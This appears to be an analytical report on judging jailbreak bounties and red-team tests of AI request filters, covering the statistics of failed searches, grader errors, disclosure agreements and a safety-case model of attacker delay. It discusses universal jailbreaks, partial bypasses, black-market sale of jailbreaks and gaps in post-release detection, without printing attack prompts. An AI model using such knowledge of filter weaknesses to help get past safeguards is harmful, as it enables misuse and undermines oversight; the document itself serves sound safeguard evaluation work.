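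Anthropic could make such complaints easier to assess by publishing how many reports it receives, what severity levels it assigns and how long it takes to answer. Its promise of a fast response does not cover the wait for a first answer. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary protections in place immediately "upon confirmation of severity", which requires someone to have read the report.

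## What a bypass shows, and what a failed search for one shows

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same bypass of Claude Fable 5. A failed search for a bypass is just as open to disagreement, because the testers who have attacked request filters had very different skills and access and worked under different rules for success.

| Test | Attackers | Access | Effort | Rule for success | Outcome |
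|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty, 2024 | 183 active invited testers | Description of the system, usually one resubmission | about 4,720 hours | One method, all 10 questions, half an unguarded model's detail | None |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | Anyone | Automatic grader, many attempts | about 3,700 hours by the 339 who passed a level | One method, all 8 questions | One |
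| Anthropic's bounty on its probe and text classifier | Bounty participants | Practice questions with rubrics | about 1,736 hours | One method, all 8 questions, half the detail | None, but one method answered more than five |
| OpenAI's test of GPT-5 | 19 biologists | API | about 380 hours | Information of practical use for a weapon | Three, which OpenAI said its output monitor would have blocked |
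| AISI's test of GPT-5.5 | Government experts | Cooperation with OpenAI | 6 hours | Every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied | One |
| AISI's test of Claude Fable 5 | Government experts | Final safeguards, before release | a few hours, then about two days | No fixed rule | Single questions answered, long tasks not reliably |
| FAR.AI's comparison | A program and one expert | APIs, with attacks that do not adapt | 1,500 combinations per model | One method, 75% of a domain's 72 requests | None on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, many on two other models |
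| Amazon's test of Fable 5 | Company researchers | Not published | Not published | No fixed rule | A partial bypass |

### The rule of three

Suppose that every hour of testing has the same small chance p of producing a universal jailbreak. The chance that n hours produce none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a failed search leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n when p is small

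Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's probe and text classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of finding one is 3 in 1,736 hours, or about one per 580 hours of similar effort. If testers found one every 580 hours on average, a search of this length would still find none about one time in 20.

One success per 580 hours is an upper limit, so the true rate could be much lower, or zero. But it could also be high enough to matter, because many people can search at once. At the limit, someone who works for 80 hours has a 13% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and a hundred such people would find about 14 between them. Anthropic would have needed more than 17,000 hours of testing without a success to lower the limit tenfold.

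The hours are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimated them from usage logs, as Sharma and colleagues had done for the 2024 bounty. Sharma and colleagues warned that heavy traffic in the logs may come from a script instead of a person, and the lower end of their confidence interval was 31% below their best estimate. If the true figure here were also 31% below the estimated 1,736 hours, the limit would be one success per 400 hours.

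The limit also depends on the definition of success. Under Anthropic's looser definition, the one high-risk vulnerability would count as universal, and the 95% upper limit would be one per 366 hours.

### Comparing two filters

The same reasoning gives a range for a filter in which testers did find high-risk vulnerabilities. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which testers would find so few only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which they would find so many only 2.5% of the time. For a single find, if μ is the expected number of finds, the two ends satisfy

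e^(−μ) (1 + μ) = 0.025 and 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025

which gives μ = 5.57 and μ = 0.025. Dividing by the number of attempts turns these into rates.

| System | Found | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals overlap over most of their length. Two filters can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly, so a direct test is better. The newer system received 22% of the combined attempts. If the two systems were equally robust, each of the 14 finds would have had a 22% chance of being in the newer one. The chance that at most one of them would be is

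0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

A gap this large in the newer system's favour would therefore appear about 15% of the time even if Anthropic had improved nothing. If the campaign had run twice as long and testers had found a second vulnerability, that probability would have been about 5%.

Anthropic's evidence is a little stronger for the design change shared by its three later systems, which read the request and answer together. Testers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on these systems. Compared with the 13 found in the separate classifiers, this gives a one-sided p of about 0.045. However, anyone who tries enough groupings after seeing the results will find one below 0.05 by chance, and Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between campaigns.

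### What these calculations assume

All of these figures treat the attempts as independent. But many are variations of one idea, and once one has failed, the failures of the others add almost no evidence. Counting testers is safer than counting attempts. None of the 183 active testers in the 2024 bounty found a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, up to 1.6% of similar testers (about one in 60) might find one in the same two months. Reporting the same result as thousands of hours without a success makes it sound much more reassuring.

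The calculations also assume that the first hour of work is as likely to succeed as the fiftieth. The universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find. If 174 people each spend ten hours on a filter, the total is about the same as in Anthropic's campaign, but nobody works long enough to develop a jailbreak that takes 30 hours.

Medical researchers have a way to avoid this assumption, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks. The paper measures how many attack strategies a tester tries before the first success on each harmful scenario. It keeps the scenarios with no success in the data, as cases where the time to success is longer than the test. The estimated share still unbroken after s strategies is

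S(s) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s)

where n_j is the number of scenarios still under attack at strategy j and d_j is the number that the tester breaks at that point.

The method works equally well for testers and the hours they work. In an invented example, ten testers start, one succeeds after 20 hours and four give up after 30. Of the five who remain, one succeeds after 60 hours and four are still trying after 100. The share without a jailbreak is then 9/10 × 4/5 = 72%, so an estimated 28% of testers would succeed within 100 hours if nobody gave up. A simple count of successes gives 20%. The estimate assumes that the testers who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who continued, but they may well have left because they were making no progress. Outsiders would need to know how long each tester worked to make this calculation for a bounty, but developers usually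 publish only totals.

Whether the testers resemble real attackers matters more than this arithmetic. For example, a limit calculated from the bounty on Anthropic's earlier cascade would not have applied to the outside experts who broke that cascade. Such a limit also applies only to the filter the testers attacked, so the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 sets no limit for Fable 5.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

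Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test with no failures should shift the odds between two hypotheses about a model. In one of Kaur's examples, a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

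Larger tests soon become impractical for rare failures. If 100,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the result can shift the odds between two possible failure rates by a factor of two or more only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

Kaur also concludes that when failures are common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true but less surprising than it sounds, because a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. In 520 prompts, a tester would expect about five failures at a 1% rate and about three at 0.5%.

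The more useful part of Kaur's argument concerns skilled attackers. Let q₁ be the chance that a search succeeds against a weak filter and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a strong one. A failed search multiplies the odds that the filter is weak by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a developer thinks its filter is equally likely to be weak or strong. It hires a team that would break a weak filter 80% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the probability that the filter is weak falls from 50% to 18%. If the developer instead hires a less capable team, which would break a weak filter 15% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 47%, even if that team worked just as many hours.

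Finding a bypass is little evidence that a filter is weak if such searches nearly always succeed. By December 2025, AISI had broken every system it had tested, so one more success would hardly have distinguished a weak filter from a strong one. For the same reason, an attack success rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often the same attack succeeds against a filter known to be good.

### What a successful bypass proves

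One universal jailbreak is enough to disprove the claim that nobody can break a filter, but that claim can't be proved by failed searches, however many there are. The jailbreak is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the filter's weakness is, because its usefulness to an attacker also depends on how long it takes to find, whether it keeps working and whether the answers it produces are correct.

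Repeatability is the easiest of these to check. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. If a method succeeds in a single attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 2.5%. If it succeeds in ten out of ten fresh attempts, the lower limit is 69%. A screenshot chosen from many attempts is weaker evidence than either result.

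How long a jailbreak remains useful depends on how the developer fixes it. If the developer blocks only the reported prompt, slightly different versions may still work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests making many variations of each jailbreak, giving them to different testers, and seeing how much the testers can still get from the model once the repairs begin.

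### When the grader is wrong

A reported success may also be false. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic grader reported many jailbreaks that were refusals. The grader checked only for a harmful phrase, which the model had quoted while refusing. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching graders flag 90% of real successes but also 30% of failures. If 5% of attempts succeed, only about 14% of the successes such a grader reports are real. The share is this low because few attempts succeed. A filter's false alarms have the same cause, since few users make harmful requests.

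FAR.AI's graders were much better, flagging 76.4% of successes and only 2.3% of failures. If 5% of attempts succeeded, about 64% of the successes they reported on single answers would be real. Against a very strong filter that let through one attempt in a thousand, only 3% would be real. A single reported success is therefore less reliable as filters improve, unless a person checks it. FAR.AI's rule that a method must work on 54 of 72 requests almost eliminates false universal jailbreaks, because scattered grading errors would hardly ever add up to 54.

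Human labellers also make mistakes. The graders disagreed with the human labels on 84 answers, so Timm and colleagues had reviewers label those answers again without seeing the earlier verdicts. The reviewers overturned 18 of the human labels, which lowered the graders' measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not have found answers that the graders and the first labeller had both judged wrongly, and the remaining error rates may be somewhat too low.

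### Partial bypasses

A partial bypass shows that the filter has a gap. To find out how large the gap is, testers can try the same method on similar requests, harder versions of the same task and longer tasks. The bypass that Amazon reported still needed to be tested on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find.

The seriousness of a bypass depends on how much the answers help an attacker, as well as on how many harmful requests it works on. Most bounties pay for the number of requests, so they are poorly suited to finding a bypass that gives an expert the one step they were missing. A developer could ask specialists which few answers would help an expert most, and pay separately for any method that obtains one of them.

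### Who joins a bounty, and why

A bounty that turns up no jailbreak is good evidence of a strong filter only if capable people had reason to try. Anthropic's top reward in 2025 was worth $520 an hour to a tester who needed 50 hours. If universal jailbreaks appear at most once every 580 hours, a tester can expect no more than about $60 an hour from the current top prize of $35,000, leaving aside rewards for partial success. Anthropic would have to offer about $300,000 to bring the figure back to $520. As a filter improves, a fixed prize buys less effort from people who could earn well elsewhere, so a lack of findings may partly reflect low expected pay.

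Experts confident in their methods will expect to need fewer hours, and some people search for other reasons, such as reputation, curiosity or free access to the model. Someone who finds a jailbreak might also sell it. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice could conceivably spend. They assume that a novice has less than $30,000, so no single novice could match Anthropic's top prize. But a seller can sell the same jailbreak to ten people for $5,000 each.

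Confidentiality requirements put some people off joining bounties. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI's biology bounty, like Anthropic's, requires a confidentiality agreement covering everything participants find. It quotes a potential participant in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty who was interested but thought such an agreement was "a lot to ask", and says that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. If the people who refuse to sign are more skilled or more independent than those who accept, a failed search will make the filter look stronger than it is.

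The agreements can also keep findings from people who need them. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may tell the other companies. Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets people tell them. It requires no confidentiality agreement and allows publication once the finder and Anthropic agree on the timing, but it paid nothing at least until August 2026. The two programmes probably attract different people, so the number of reports they receive can't show whether Anthropic's biology or cyber filter is stronger.

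Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements cover the harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed. They also want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and inform every affected company, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. Both have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper says SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025. Still, their proposal would solve a problem with the evidence, because the company that built a filter now usually decides whether anyone has broken it.

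If a bounty reuses the same questions, testers learn what a passing answer contains. Clymer and colleagues compare several ways to handle this. The developer can hide the expected answers and penalise wrong submissions heavily, much as a real attacker loses time by following bad advice. It can hide the answers but allow one penalty-free submission every five minutes. Or it can show testers the answers, which makes their task easier than an attacker's, so a failed search for a bypass is more convincing. This last option needs a rule against pasting the answer into the prompt and having the model repeat it.

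Some companies receive no reports of jailbreaks because they provide no way to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security problems, while only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. If a company has no reporting channel, a lack of jailbreak reports is not evidence that its filter works.

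According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that a disclosure programme does not by itself make a model safer. They advised developers to define the programme's scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open what incentives to offer.

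### From attacker effort to a claim about risk

A developer that knows how long its filter resists attack still has to decide whether that is long enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for this. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then describes the safeguards and documents the evidence that they work, preferably with outside help. It also plans regular reassessments, then judges whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

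The procedure does not specify how many hours of resistance are enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI presents Clymer and colleagues' paper, which it helped write, as one way to set such thresholds. The paper is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a certain amount of expected harm by helping novices with one kind of large-scale attack.

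The developer pays testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how many they obtain over time. When the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their time instead, because repeated bans would interrupt the search. The penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Testers must not own shares in the company, so that they don't profit from a successful launch.

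Next, the developer estimates how the delay affects attackers. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful attack, f(t) the distribution of how long people persist, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker makes Q harmful requests per unit of time without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for the first r requests takes an extra time E(r), then

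p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

In other words, an attacker with r answers has the same chance of success as before but needs longer to get them.

Suppose ten novices a year start a project that requires 300 answers. Each can ask ten questions a day, and those who get all the answers have a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, the questions take 30 days. If 40% of novices persist that long, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of novices persist for 90 days, the number falls to 0.05. The developer multiplies this number by D, subtracts the risk that would exist without its AI system, and compares the difference with its limit.

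Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for example, that safeguards only delay attackers and do not change what they ask. The developer also has to make the calculation for every version it offers because, as GovAI points out, one model may have different safeguards for different users. Evidence about Fable 5, for instance, would not cover Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

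### The weakest step

A delay of 60 days protects the public only while every attacker has to search for a jailbreak. Once someone publishes or sells a universal one, E(r) falls almost to zero, and in the example the risk returns to 0.4 successful attacks a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to keep testing after release and to fix any dangerous weakness within a month of finding it. In their example simulation, after a universal jailbreak appears, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers need time to finish their projects. If the fix takes a month, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak.

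A month is probably enough to repair a filter, at least against a known technique. Anthropic has retrained a classifier in under an hour, though deployment can take days. It brought Fable 5 back with a new filter 19 days after the government's order. Noticing the jailbreak is harder, because someone who buys it on a closed forum may set off few flags and has no reason to report it.

The developer's own testers might find the same weakness, but a better filter makes them less likely to find it in time. Ten people working full-time for two months would spend about 3,200 hours. If finding a universal jailbreak took an average of 580 hours, they would almost certainly find one. If it took 5,800 hours, they would have only a 42% chance of finding any, and the one they found might not be the one attackers were using. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers search social media and buy jailbreaks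 as well. This helps only if testers can get into the places where attackers trade. A security company did find the forum posts in the case of the Russian-speaking criminal who sold a hacking tool built on Claude, and the first post appeared nearly three months before the advertisement for the finished product.

A developer could test this part of the safety case directly by asking a trusted outsider to post a harmless stand-in for a jailbreak on the forums where real ones circulate, then timing how long its monitoring team takes to notice. The stand-in could be a method that unlocks an innocuous phrase the filter normally blocks. Repeating this 20 times would show whether two months is realistic. Even if the team found all 20 in time, it could still be missing up to about 14% of similar releases, at 95% confidence.

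Even fast detection would not prevent every kind of harm. The safety case assumes that a harmful project takes a novice weeks or months, and Clymer and colleagues leave attacks that need only a few requests as an open problem. Someone who gets a working exploit from a model may use it the same afternoon, before a reviewer has seen the first flag. The safety case also covers only novices, while Anthropic worries about well-resourced groups too. A developer would need evidence about those groups from testers with similar skills and budgets, which a bounty open mainly to individuals can't provide.
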